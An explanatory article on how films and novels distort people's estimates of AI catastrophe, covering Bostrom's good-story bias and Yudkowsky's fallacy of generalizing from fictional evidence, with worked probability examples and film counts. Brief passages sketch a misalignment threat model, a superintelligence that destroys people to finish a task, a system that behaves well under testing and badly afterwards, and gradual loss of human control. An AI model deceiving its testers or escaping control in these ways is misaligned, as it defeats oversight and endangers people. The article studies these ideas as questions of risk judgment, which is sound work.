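# Good-story bias and generalizing from fictional evidence about AI

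## Why people judge future AI by stories

Good-story bias and generalizing from fictional evidence are two mistakes people can make when estimating how likely a future event is. Good-story bias means overestimating the probability of futures that make good stories, because people hear those stories more often and the futures come to feel familiar. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed the term. Generalizing from fictional evidence means predicting the future from invented events as if they had really happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) described this mistake. Both papers discuss several technologies, including nanotechnology, but artificial intelligence is the one featured in famous films.

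Most dangers have a track record. Bostrom points out that car crashes, earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents such as those at Chernobyl and Bhopal are kinds of disaster that have happened many times, and that societies have learned to manage them by trial and error. There is no such record for an AI system that kills everyone or takes permanent control of the world. Smaller AI accidents do happen and are relevant, but it takes further argument to draw conclusions from them about a catastrophe. The probability of such a catastrophe is therefore a judgment, and people base judgments on whatever comes to mind.

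Many people seem to think first of a film when they hear about advanced AI. Yudkowsky's essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* opens by saying that when he brings up the subject, the first reply he gets more than half the time is a question about the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robot stories. This is his impression from before 2008, and he gives no count. It might be right, because science fiction is where most discussion of the future takes place, according to the economist Robin Hanson's *The Economics of Science Fiction*. Hanson observed that academics say almost nothing about the future beyond the next few years because they do not want to look like the wishful thinkers who dominate the subject. Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about risks to the survival of humanity. Researchers have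 since written a great deal about the dangers of AI, but the public may not have read it.

The lack of a record may also lead people to underestimate risk. Yudkowsky cites a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently experienced as the upper limit of what a flood could do. He suspects that people underestimate the risk of human extinction for the same reason, since humanity has never experienced one. So a lack of experience could make someone too calm about AI in general while films make the same person too worried about one kind of AI disaster, and the two errors need not cancel out.

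### Three films

Three films come up often in discussions of future AI. In *The Terminator* and its sequels, a military computer network starts a nuclear war and sends machines to kill the survivors. In *The Matrix*, machines keep people in capsules and feed their minds a simulated world. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer that runs a spacecraft kills most of the crew after two of them plan to disconnect it.

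Yudkowsky remarks that journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot child. The journalists did not believe that either film would come true, but they took their list of possible answers from the two films.

### Probabilities without a record

When people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, they disagree about a subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly someone expects an event given what they know. This number need not summarise how often the event has happened, and it cannot if the event has never happened. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as a risk because the people deciding whether to go ahead had to rely on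 what they knew then.

Nick Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and he called this his subjective opinion. There are no past cases to check the figure against, so anyone who disputes it has to dispute his reasoning. The lack of past cases also makes it easy for a half-remembered film to influence such an estimate without the estimator noticing.

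Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The harm must affect all of humanity and be impossible to recover from. A genocide doesn't qualify because it destroys one people and leaves others, and a world war with conventional weapons doesn't because humanity could eventually rebuild. Extinction is the clearest example, but a world where people survive with no chance of ever regaining their freedom or their prospects would also qualify.

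Many researchers who worry about existential risk from AI worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. In an example from Bostrom, people build a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, and ask it to solve a mathematical problem. To solve it, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine acts without malice. Its makers wanted an answer without such destruction, but the goal they gave it covered only the answer. Films about robot armies are a poor introduction to this case, partly because it involves no war or soldiers.

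Getting from a case like that to a probability requires a threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and how likely each step is. A crude threat model for misalignment might have four steps: developers build a system that can outwit people, its goals differ from the ones they meant to give it, it gains the means to act on those goals, and nobody stops it in time. If each step had a 50 percent chance of following from the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 6 percent. These numbers are invented, but a critic who thinks the third step is much less likely can change it to 5 percent and see the total fall to about 0.6 percent. Bostrom describes doing this for every danger one can think of, by listing the specific ways things could go wrong, giving each a probability, and subtracting the total from one to get the chance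 of avoiding them all.

In *The Terminator*, a military builds a very capable machine, the machine gets control of nuclear weapons, and it uses them. A threat model also has steps like these, along with an estimate of how likely each one is. A viewer of the film sees every step happen but learns nothing about how likely it is.

### What a film is worth as evidence

There is a standard way to say how much an observation should change a probability. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if a claim is true than if it is false:

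likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the claim is true) ÷ P(observation, if the claim is false)

Updating means multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, so in that case the observation is not evidence for or against the claim.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that machines will one day wage war on humanity. She then hears that a studio has released a film about a robot war. Studios make such films to sell tickets, so say there is an 80 percent chance that one would have made such a film by now, whether or not the war is coming. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is 1, so her odds remain 1 to 9 and her estimate should stay at 10 percent. Ten more films would not change this, because each would also have a ratio of 1. People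 who find the subject too much like a film tend to miss that the films also give her no reason to go below 10 percent.

Now suppose she reads a reliable report, perhaps much duller than the film, of a military system that ignored an order to stand down. If such a report is four times as likely in a world heading for a war with machines as in one that is not, her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 percent.

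All of this assumes that the studio would be equally willing to make the film either way. The physicist and science fiction writer John Cramer gave reasons to believe something close to this in *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990), the newsletter of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. He wrote that a good story needs conflict, tension, a small cast, a future that readers can still recognise, and no technology so powerful that it spoils the suspense. Those requirements are the same whatever the future holds. He added that global nuclear war had not happened, although stories about its aftermath were popular.

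This last example is weaker than it looks, because a war that did not happen may still have been likely. Bostrom thinks all-out nuclear war had a substantial probability during the Cold War. Writers presumably took up the theme because the missiles existed. Someone who knew nothing else about the period could have learned a little from the number of such novels, so the ratio for them was probably somewhat above 1. But a reader who already knew about the missiles would have learned almost nothing more from the novels. Similarly, if a screenwriter has learned something true about AI from engineers, a viewer can ask the engineers directly, and the film then adds nothing to what they told her.

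### Fiction, forecast, thought experiment, real case

Novels, forecasts, philosophers' examples and accident reports can all be stories in which a technology does terrible harm. People quote them side by side but should treat them very differently.

Fiction writers make up events, and their job is to give readers a good experience. In *Pitfalls of Prophecy* (2009), the science fiction critic Gary Westfahl notes that writers in the genre repeatedly have to explain that they are not trying to predict the future. They explore a range of possible futures to entertain readers or give them something to think about. Scientific American's *Shamans of Small* describes "What if...?" as the genre's central question and treats the answers as literature, not science. So when someone takes a film for a prediction, the mistake is usually the viewer's.

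An author can also use a story to make a forecast about the actual world. Bostrom's essay "The World in 2050" comes close to this. According to a Foresight Institute notice, three polymaths in 2050 debate the dangers of destructive nanotechnology in a virtual-reality broadcast. They conclude that slowing down would only make things worse, because it takes greater-than-human intelligence to build the defences. Readers can check and dispute the claim about defences, but having a fictional character say it adds no support. If a forecaster would have written a different story had she expected a different future, her story does have a likelihood ratio other than 1, but as evidence it is worth only as much as her opinion.

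Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator is a thought experiment that tests a comforting general claim, that an AI with a harmless task will do no harm. The scenario doesn't need to be likely, because a single coherent counterexample refutes a claim that something could never happen. Even many counterexamples, though, would not show how probable it is.

Yudkowsky complains that people treat *The Terminator* as if it were a real event, and therefore evidence about AI. Bostrom cites a real case in which Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice, accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The accident is evidence that well-meaning scientists can create a deadly virus by mistake, which the same plot in a thriller would not be. It shows this only for mice, and people can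 argue about how far it carries over to human diseases.

### Where the two ideas came from

Cramer's remarks on storytelling and prophecy appeared in 1990. Bostrom presented an early version of his paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001 and published it the next year, with good-story bias as one short passage in a long survey of ways the world might end. It is unclear whether he knew Cramer's piece, though he thanks Hanson for comments, and Hanson has since quoted Cramer at length on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The forum LessWrong traces Yudkowsky's phrase to a talk he gave in 2003, but that date is uncertain because a contributor added the talk to the page only in November 2021, according to the edit history in LessWrong (2009). The phrase certainly appears in the 31 August 2006 draft of Yudkowsky's chapter, where he calls Bostrom's idea related. He published his essay on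 the subject on 16 October 2007, according to MinibearRex (2011), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, a post for a group rereading his work.

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky ran an experiment on how stories affect people's expectations. Bostrom introduces good-story bias with the word "suppose" and says only that it could be quite powerful. It is therefore an open question whether fiction changes people's beliefs even when they know it is made up, and whether more detail strengthens the effect. If it does affect ordinary viewers, it may or may not affect AI researchers or the officials who regulate AI. Campaigners sometimes use fiction to warn the public about AI, and sceptics sometimes dismiss the danger because it sounds like fiction. If a film is no evidence about the future, both may be making a mistake.

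## Good-story bias: which futures get told and which seem likely

Bostrom makes a four-step argument for good-story bias in one paragraph, under the heading "Psychological biases?"

1. Much of what people hear about the future comes from films, television and novels.
2. These stories shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, because a scenario they have met many times feels more real.
3. Storytellers pick scenarios that are fun to watch or read.
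4. People therefore overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories and underestimate the probability of dull ones.

He offers the claim about people's sense of realism as a supposition, and he supports the claim about storytellers by asking when the reader last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilization to replace it. He thinks such an extinction may be much more probable than heroes driving off monsters or robot soldiers, but it would not be much fun to watch. An audience that never sees it may come to find it too far-fetched to take seriously.

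Anyone who accepts the argument should move some probability from exciting scenarios to boring ones. For existential risks, Bostrom concludes that probability should shift towards those that are harder to sell as stories. He also thinks the correction might raise the probability of "the existential risks as a group". He is right to be tentative, because the total can also go down, as the worked example below shows.

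He calls the data on how people misjudge risk ambiguous. About three quarters of motorists think they are safer than the typical driver, and in one survey 94 percent of sociologists thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. These findings concern people's optimism about themselves, and it is hard to see what they imply about films. The closest he comes to evidence about stories is the common belief that the public overestimates heavily publicised dangers such as plane crashes and murders. But he also cites a study's argument that the available data are consistent with the public estimating risks rationally, apart from a slight bias. He warns that even firm evidence of bias about personal risks would not easily apply to existential ones.

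The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, has a short entry on good-story bias that describes a slightly different mistake, which is shaping one's predictions so that they sound good as stories. A forecaster could do that without ever having watched a film. The mistake Bostrom describes comes from watching a lot of television, and it doesn't require any taste for drama.

### What storytellers leave out

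Bostrom says little about which futures make good stories. John Cramer's constraints on science fiction writers, from the Foresight Institute newsletter, are more useful on this question. Cramer was writing about nanotechnology, but his constraints apply to AI too. Hanson quoted them on Overcoming Bias and said he would love to see a more detailed analysis along the same lines.

A good story needs conflict, which rules out both Bostrom's sudden extinction, in which nobody has time to fight back, and a century in which AI systems work roughly as intended. The technology can't be too powerful either, or there is no suspense. Cramer describes a novel by Jeffrey Carver in which one faction keeps nanotechnology to itself as a kind of secret magic, and the rest of civilization goes on as if nobody had invented it. Writers limit superintelligence in similar ways. Sci-fi interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018),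 a series of blog posts surveying AI in films and television, asks what the plot could be if a machine can outthink the human characters at every step. One answer is to make the machine less clever than its reputation, as with Skynet, the military network in *The Terminator*. Another is to make it brand new, with weaknesses that people can still exploit. A benevolent superintelligence may leave a writer without a plot, because nothing goes wrong.

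A fictional future also has to look enough like the present for an audience to follow it. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future*, an essay posted online, gives the example of *Star Trek*, where humans are still in charge even though the ships have very capable computers. Viewers would not enjoy watching people lounge about while machines did the work.

Stories also tend to have small casts, because writers can only develop a few characters, while a real technological revolution involves thousands of important people. Cramer discusses a novel by Leo Frankowski in which two clever men hold all the new biotechnology, which spares the author most of the problems of a real revolution. Some researchers take seriously a slow loss of human control over AI, in which thousands of companies and governments hand over one decision after another, but the number of people involved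 would make it very hard to film.

Cramer's last constraint is that a character can't be much more intelligent than the author. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who wrote science fiction, expected accelerating technology to lead to an upheaval he called the Singularity. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime*, the characters are in suspended animation when it happens and wake to find nearly everyone gone, so Vinge never has to describe the event.

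So the constraints exclude some disasters and some of the best futures. Cramer concluded that the realistic course of nanotechnology probably wouldn't make a good story, and that nobody should expect science fiction to predict it. He added that, as far as he knew, no science fiction story had predicted AIDS or the fall of the Iron Curtain. These misses are weak evidence of a slant, because forecasters who were not writing stories presumably missed most of these events too.

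### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the constraints could affect a person's estimates. Suppose there are four possible futures: a robot war that heroes win (1 percent), sudden extinction (4 percent), a slow and permanent loss of human control (5 percent), and an uneventful future (90 percent). The two existential outcomes add up to 9 percent. Now suppose that how likely each outcome feels is its true probability multiplied by how often people hear it told, rescaled so the total is 100 percent.

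Suppose storytellers tell the robot war 30 times and the uneventful future 3 times for each time they tell either existential outcome. The products are then 30 for the robot war, 4 and 5 for the existential outcomes, and 270 for the uneventful future. The existential outcomes make up 9 of the total of 309, or about 3 percent. If storytellers tell the uneventful future only 0.3 times for each existential story, its product falls to 27, the total falls to 66, and the existential outcomes' share rises to about 14 percent.

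| Outcome | True probability | Weight, case A | Feels like, case A | Weight, case B | Feels like, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot war that heroes win | 1% | 30 | 9.7% | 30 | 45.5% |
| Sudden extinction | 4% | 1 | 1.3% | 1 | 6.1% |
| Slow loss of control | 5% | 1 | 1.6% | 1 | 7.6% |
| Uneventful future | 90% | 3 | 87.4% | 0.3 | 40.9% |

In case A, someone relying on her intuitions should triple her estimate of existential risk, as Bostrom thought might be necessary. In case B she should cut it by about a third. The general rule is:

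felt probability = true probability × weight ÷ average weight

An outcome feels less likely than it is if its storytelling weight is below the average weight, which counts each outcome in proportion to its true probability. The uneventful future has 90 percent of the probability, so its weight largely determines the average. With the other weights fixed, the existential outcomes feel as likely as they are when the uneventful future's weight is about 0.68. They feel less likely than they are if that weight is higher, and more likely if it is lower.

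Bostrom's advice to give more credence to boring hypotheses also applies to the most boring one, an uneventful century. Following the advice consistently could therefore raise or lower a person's estimate of existential risk, depending on which boring futures they had neglected more.

His advice about shifting probability among existential risks holds up better. If storytellers told the slow loss of control five times as often as sudden extinction, a true ratio of 5 to 4 between them would feel like 25 to 4. This comparison leaves out the uneventful future, so it doesn't depend on how often people hear about that future.

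Many people make a claim that sounds like the opposite of Bostrom's. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* holds that entertainment strongly shapes how people see AI, and that it often ignores the technology's potential in favour of our worst fears. If so, we would expect people to be more afraid of AI than the facts warrant. This can happen in the example. The three outcomes in which AI goes badly wrong have a true total probability of 10 percent, but they feel like about 13 percent in case A and 59 percent in case B. In case A, then, the viewer is too afraid of AI in general, yet she gives extinction and permanent loss of control only a third of their true probability. A survey that asked only whether she was worried about AI would miss that underestimate.

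The multiplication is crude, because doubling the number of films won't necessarily make a robot war feel twice as likely, and some viewers may hardly be affected.

### How films about AI end

Counts of real films can replace some of the invented weights. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an analysis in a statistics newsletter, used a model to classify more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia. AI appeared in nearly 15 percent of mainstream films this decade. It was a villain about half the time, a share that had stayed constant for seventy years. This is well below the popular view that AI is nearly always the villain, as in the headline of DW's *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025). The newsletter interprets its result as a roughly 50 percent chance, according to the movies, that AI will seek our annihilation. That doesn't follow, because a villain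 can have smaller ambitions. The killer doll in *M3GAN* endangers the people around her, but humanity survives.

The blog Sci-fi interfaces scored each film or programme from −2, very negative about AI, to 2, very positive. *The Terminator* got −2, and *Star Trek: The Next Generation* got 2 because of its likeable android, Data. The average was only slightly below zero, and it had been rising since the 1920s. The scores are the blogger's own judgments, which he admits are arguable. He would expect a negative slant anyway, because a studio can make a robot the villain without offending any country.

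For estimating existential risk, the endings matter more than the tone. Boyd, in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, sorted 157 AI films by how they end:

| Ending | Films | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Threat averted | 81 | 52% |
| No doom | 56 | 36% |
| Full doom | 20 | 13% |

Boyd argues that the pattern exists because mainstream films need a resolution and it's hard to make sequels after everyone has lost. Two recent films discussed by the news site Verdict fit the pattern. In *T.I.M.* the heroine stops a robot with a safe phrase, and in *Atlas* the heroine defeats an AI that plans to kill half of humanity.

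This is a hobbyist's dataset with some inconsistencies. Boyd gives the number of films as 61 at one point, and he defines a category for threats that are still active at the end of the film but leaves it out of his totals. Still, the overall pattern is plausible. The full-doom films are also much less bleak than Bostrom's sudden extinction, since none that Boyd describes ends with everyone dying at once without warning. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a computer takes over and governs people. In *The Matrix*, the machines keep them in a simulation, and several other films are about survivors.

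His counts can serve as weights in the worked example. He doesn't separate sudden extinction from loss of control, so the two have to be combined into one outcome with a probability of 9 percent. If the 20 full-doom films get a weight of 1, the 81 films where people avert the threat get about 4 and the 56 no-doom films get 2.8. Existential risk then feels like about 3 percent, which is close to case A and supports Bostrom.

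But some of the films Boyd counts as "no doom" are eventful. They include *Blade Runner*; *Her*, in which the AI systems outgrow people and leave; and *WALL-E*, which takes place after people have abandoned a ruined Earth. If only 6 of the 56 films showed something like an ordinary future, the weight would drop to 0.3 and existential risk would feel like about 22 percent. The bias changes direction at about 19 films. So its direction depends on how many of these films a viewer would remember as showing an ordinary future, which Boyd did not try to count.

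It is also unclear what should count as exposure to an uneventful future. By Stat Significant's count, about 85 percent of mainstream films have no AI in them. Most of these are not about the future, but an ordinary romantic comedy might still make an uneventful future feel normal, and everyday life presumably does this far more than any film. If all of this counts, its weight is enormous and Bostrom's conclusion is safe, but if only stories about the future count, the matter is much closer. Bostrom's stated argument is about stories, but most people's sense of what is normal also comes from everyday life.

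The mix of futures in fiction also changes over time. The Pudding's *who killed the world?* (2024) covers the 200 science fiction films and programmes with the most votes from IMDb users in each decade since the 1950s. In a typical 1950s story, a mysterious threat faces a world like the viewer's own, and the heroes use science to deal with it. Today's stories more often start in a world that is already worse than ours, according to Laughing Squid's *How the Tone of Science Fiction Has Changed From Positive to Negative*, which summarises the project. Someone who grew up on the older stories might be too confident that heroes will win, while someone who grew up on the newer ones might find lasting ruin easy to imagine. The project used ChatGPT to classify the content, according to ChartHead's *New story* (2024), so the trend depends partly on how accurate those classifications are.

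Fiction about AI looks darker when you count what the machines do than when you count how the films end. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall the decisions that AI systems and robots make in 824 works, including novels and some nonfiction. In a sample of these, the machines' choices matched what human judges wanted only 21.2 percent of the time. However, the sample contained only 51 questions, and the researchers had asked for critical moments, where a plot is most likely to need a bad decision. The language model also worked from memory and made mistakes, including about Skynet's reason for launching its nuclear strike. Sermanet and colleagues noticed the influence of conflict themselves. One rule the model drew from the 1920 play *R.U.R.* forbids starting violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense".

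The choice of subjects is skewed too. Sci-fi interfaces compared the lessons of AI films and programmes with the recommendations in several manifestos about AI, and found that 22 recommendations matched something on screen and 27 did not. It also listed 12 recurring lessons unrelated to the professionals' concerns, including questions about whether an AI should be a legal person. So someone who learned about AI only from the screen would be unfamiliar with more than half of what the manifestos recommended.

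### How much people rely on these stories

Most people have seen at least one film about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 percent of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also cites a survey in which 58 percent said they got information about AI from movies, television and social media. That figure combines Hollywood films, news broadcasts and friends' posts, so it doesn't measure how much of the information comes from fiction.

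Other sources may have the opposite effect. The same study cites an analysis of the *New York Times* and associated content that found consistently more optimistic than pessimistic coverage of AI over time. It also cites a British survey by Cave and colleagues that presented people with eight common stories about AI and found that a strong majority of the stories caused more concern than excitement. A typical person may therefore have both frightening films and cheerful news in mind, and the bias Bostrom describes may be only one influence among several.

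*Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* offers a rule of thumb: be a little more sceptical of a prediction if it could be the plot of a successful book or film, if its coming true would mean living in interesting times, and if it is due in the next three or four decades. The essay's main example is *Contagion*, a 2011 pandemic film made with a scientist's advice, in which the virus kills 25 to 30 percent of the people it infects, often within 48 hours, and society comes close to collapse. The essay puts the fatality rate of the real pandemic of 2020 at 1 percent or less for people under 70, and says death usually came at least two weeks after exposure.

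The film did exaggerate, as one would expect from Cramer's constraints. But if someone in 2019 had predicted a global pandemic within ten years, the answer to all three questions would have been yes, and the rule would have lowered the reader's confidence in a prediction that was about to come true. The screenwriters had reason to exaggerate how deadly the virus was and how fast it killed, so those were the details to doubt, while the chance of a pandemic was a question for epidemiologists.

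## Generalizing from fictional evidence: the argument and its limits

Good-story bias builds up over many stories, because it comes from hearing about some futures more often than others. Generalizing from fictional evidence, the mistake Yudkowsky described in a 2007 essay, can happen after a single film. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* and no other science fiction can still reason from it as though it had happened. The essay gives several arguments against doing this, and some are stronger than others.

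### Yudkowsky's argument, claim by claim

Yudkowsky grants that nobody who brings up *The Matrix* thinks it is true. But he argues, like Westfahl, that a science fiction writer is telling a story and not making a forecast. This is his answer to the defense that the writer has already done some thinking about the future, which it would be wasteful to ignore.

Yudkowsky thinks it would not be enough for viewers to learn how storytellers distort the future and correct for it, because a story has no room for a probability distribution, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In his parody of a story that tries to include one, Bob Merkelthud creeps through an alien spacecraft holding a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 percent, a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 percent, and something else with 5 percent. Two made-up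 scholarly papers then disagree about whether something eats him. An author can write an ignorant character but can't tell the reader "I don't know" about what happens next. Mark Twain came close in "A Medieval Romance", which breaks off when the narrator admits he can't see how to get his hero out of trouble, but the joke works because readers expect an ending.

Letting dice decide a story's plot would not make it a good forecast, as Yudkowsky explained to a reader who had tried writing a story with the rules of a role-playing game. A stock market analyst who sees a 60 percent chance of a rise has to be able to report that probability, not roll a 7 on a ten-sided die and announce that the market will fall. A large collection of stories might do better than one, much as some Go programs judge a position by playing many random games from it and counting the wins. But that method works because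 the programs know the rules of Go and pick moves at random, whereas nobody knows what rules will govern the next century and storytellers choose plots that sell.

Even people who reject everything in a film can let it determine which questions they ask. Yudkowsky argues that someone who starts from *The Matrix* pictures robot armies winning a long war, and then asks who will win, who should win, and whether AIs will really be like that. They don't ask how many different kinds of mind an AI could have, how much depends on the way developers start out, or what people could do about the danger. He compares this to a debate on gun control, in which no supporter of gun rights would want the host to introduce him as a "shooting freak". Hollywood scriptwriters accidentally frame discussions of AI in a similar way.

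This seems to merit concern even if nobody believes the film. A speaker can remedy it in one sentence by saying that the film is about the wrong problem. One reader of the essay compared film references to lossy compression, which makes a computer file much smaller but introduces some errors. Mentioning *The Matrix* conveys a simulated world in a second, but the speaker then has to rule out the parts that don't apply.

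Yudkowsky also thinks viewers treat the plot of *The Terminator* as an "illustrative historical case", something that happened elsewhere. They don't take it for prophecy, because people who had seen the films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. But when he says "suppose we build a very smart AI", they ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the tone of someone asking whether it led to nuclear war on Alpha Centauri. His evidence is how people sound to him in conversation. Some of them may be joking, and others may be using the film as a quick way to express a serious worry about military AI.

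People form categories from a few examples. Someone who sees three zebras reasonably expects the next striped, horse-shaped animal to resemble them. Someone who sees three Borg, the cold, heavy-footed humans with machine implants in *Star Trek*, comes to expect the same coldness from anyone with a computer connected to the brain. Yudkowsky says journalists then wonder whether the future will contain Borg, when they should ask how anyone knows that such a connection makes people less kind. He calls the expectation of coldness a racial stereotype with no evidence behind it.

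Yudkowsky worries most that people who remember a story stop imagining things for themselves. He quotes George Orwell on how ready-made phrases take over a writer's thinking, and a passage by Robert Pirsig about a student who can't write about the town of Bozeman because she is trying to repeat things she has heard instead of looking at it. Pirsig's book is an autobiographical novel, and he admits that he changed a lot for effect, so this example may itself be partly fictional evidence. The claim could also be wrong about heavy readers. One commenter on the essay argued that people who read no science fiction picture the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks, because they haven't met a hundred other versions. Reading many novels may widen a person's imagination even if seeing one film narrows it.

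### How much evidence it takes to find a hypothesis

Yudkowsky makes a more technical argument for not starting from a film. He calls the idea that AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a "100-bit proposition". One bit of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds on a claim. A 100-bit proposition is so specific that its odds before any evidence are 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 to 1.27 × 10³⁰. That is roughly the chance of correctly guessing 100 coin tosses in a row.

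After *n* bits of evidence the odds are:

odds = 2ⁿ ÷ 2¹⁰⁰

| Bits of evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 50 | 1 to 2⁵⁰ | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 108 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

It takes 98 bits of evidence to raise the hypothesis from practically impossible to 20 percent, where it is worth discussing, and ten more to make it almost certain. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to find the hypothesis among all the others, and little to check it afterwards.

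Most of the information needed to solve a murder goes into narrowing down the suspects. Picking out one killer from eight billion people takes about 33 bits, and narrowing the list to five suspects takes nearly 31 of them. Detectives who chose a name at random from the phone book and asked only whether that person did it would skip almost the whole investigation, however carefully they then questioned him. In Yudkowsky's view, someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* makes the same mistake. The work they skip includes weighing what one can and can't predict, deciding which questions matter, and leaving room for events that nobody has thought of.

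A scenario that a scriptwriter has thought up may be likelier than one drawn at random, because the writer will have rejected some nonsense, but the difference is small. If it made the scenario 32 times as likely, that would be 5 bits, and the claim would still need 93 more to reach 20 percent.

The figure of 100 is more open to dispute. Yudkowsky uses it as an illustration and doesn't derive it, and the right number depends on how much of the film a person means. A scenario with capsules, a simulated city and a band of rebels is very specific, while "machines take control and keep people alive but powerless" is much less so. Someone who initially gives that broader scenario a 1 percent chance needs fewer than 7 bits of evidence to reach even odds. The argument is strong against treating a film's plot as a serious possibility but weak against its general idea, which is often all people mean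 when they mention a film.

### Fallacy, bias or framing error

Generalizing from fictional evidence is a fallacy only if someone makes an argument from the fiction, such as that military AIs tend to start nuclear wars because one did in *The Terminator*. This argument has the same form as the reasoning about zebras, and the form is fine, but it rests on zero observed cases. In the LessWrong definition, the writer "selected" the material as well as inventing it. This matters because a novelist who used only true facts would still have chosen them for the sake of the story.

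Few people would state that argument out loud. Someone might see the film, find a robot war easier to imagine, and give it a higher probability without being able to say why. This is a bias rather than a flawed argument, and it works through availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A journalist who asks whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.* hasn't estimated a probability. The journalist has made a framing error, because the question leaves out nearly all the possible answers.

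Yudkowsky puts all of these under one name, which may be why he finds that some people dispute the word "fallacy". Distinguishing them is useful because the remedies differ. The journalist needs to ask a different question. A person who makes the bad argument can drop it once someone points it out, but a person with the bias may agree that the film is fiction and still give the same inflated number.

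Good-story bias would disappear if storytellers told each future as often as its probability warranted, but a viewer who counted one of those stories as a past event would still be generalizing from fictional evidence. Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk and chance, described a third mistake, the narrative fallacy, in which people join real events into a neat story of cause and effect, then believe they understand what happened and could have predicted it. Someone who explains yesterday's stock market crash this way has the facts right but has made up the connections between them, whereas the scriptwriters of *The Terminator* made up both.

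### Ideas that a story brings to mind

In a 2010 reply to Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, agreed that fiction gives people little evidence but argued that it can give them insight. By insight he mostly meant a possibility they had not considered that deserves more than a negligible probability. His example was *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a 1992 novel by Vernor Vinge, which he credited with several ideas that had greatly influenced his life.

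Only a reasoner with limited computing power can use insight of this kind, because an ideal reasoner would already have considered every possibility and its consequences. Wei Dai was partly answering an earlier post, *When does an insight count as evidence?*, which uses the example of P = NP, the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Someone who knows the axioms of set theory has, in a sense, all the relevant information but still doesn't know the answer. A clever idea for a proof would help her a great deal without adding any observation about the world.

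A novel or film can help in a smaller way, by suggesting a possibility someone had missed. Suppose a woman has listed the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe, but has not thought of a system that behaves well during testing and badly afterwards. She sees a film with that plot, adds the possibility to her list, and has to give it a probability. She reads about how developers test their systems and settles on 5 percent. Her estimate rose by five points after she saw the film, but her reason for choosing 5 percent over 1 or 20 came from her reading.

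From the outside, this looks exactly like someone who was frightened by a film and raised her estimate. She can ask herself whether she would have chosen the same number if she had found the idea in a dull memo, but that is hard to answer honestly because she can't unsee the film. Wei Dai left open whether people can learn to tell insights from distractions. One of his readers said that *1984* had once seemed to give him an amazingly useful perspective, but he later decided it had made him too paranoid.

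A list of AI scenarios drawn only from films would include several kinds of robot war but no sudden extinction, since storytellers avoid that subject. Someone could judge every scenario on the list perfectly and still misjudge the overall risk, because the list is incomplete. Fiction is therefore a safe source of ideas only for people who also have other sources.

### What a reaction to a story is evidence of

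*Learning from counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post from 2020, defends fiction on other grounds. It argues that readers can learn about themselves from their reactions to a story, which are real even though the events are invented. Its example is a scene from *Doctor Who* in which a struggling Vincent van Gogh travels to 2010 and hears a museum curator praise his work. The scene left the post's author more motivated, and more willing to let other people's feelings about a piece of work outweigh an occasional fit of despair about it.

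Learning about one's own values from fiction is different from gaining a new hypothesis about the world. A viewer of *The Matrix* might be horrified by the people in the capsules even though they seem comfortable, and realise that comfort is not all she cares about. That is a good reason for her to think such a future would be worse than she had supposed, but not to think it more or less likely.

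A commenter on *Learning from counterfactuals* doubted that people can keep the two apart. Suppose a novelist wrongly believes that some policy leads to a happy result, and writes a novel in which it does. A reader who enjoys the ending may come to support the policy. Anyone who can guess which endings readers like could therefore win their support for almost anything by writing the right novel. Even a reader who concludes only that the result would be good may be mistaken, because the novelist also invented the characters' happiness, and people are bad at predicting what will make them happy.

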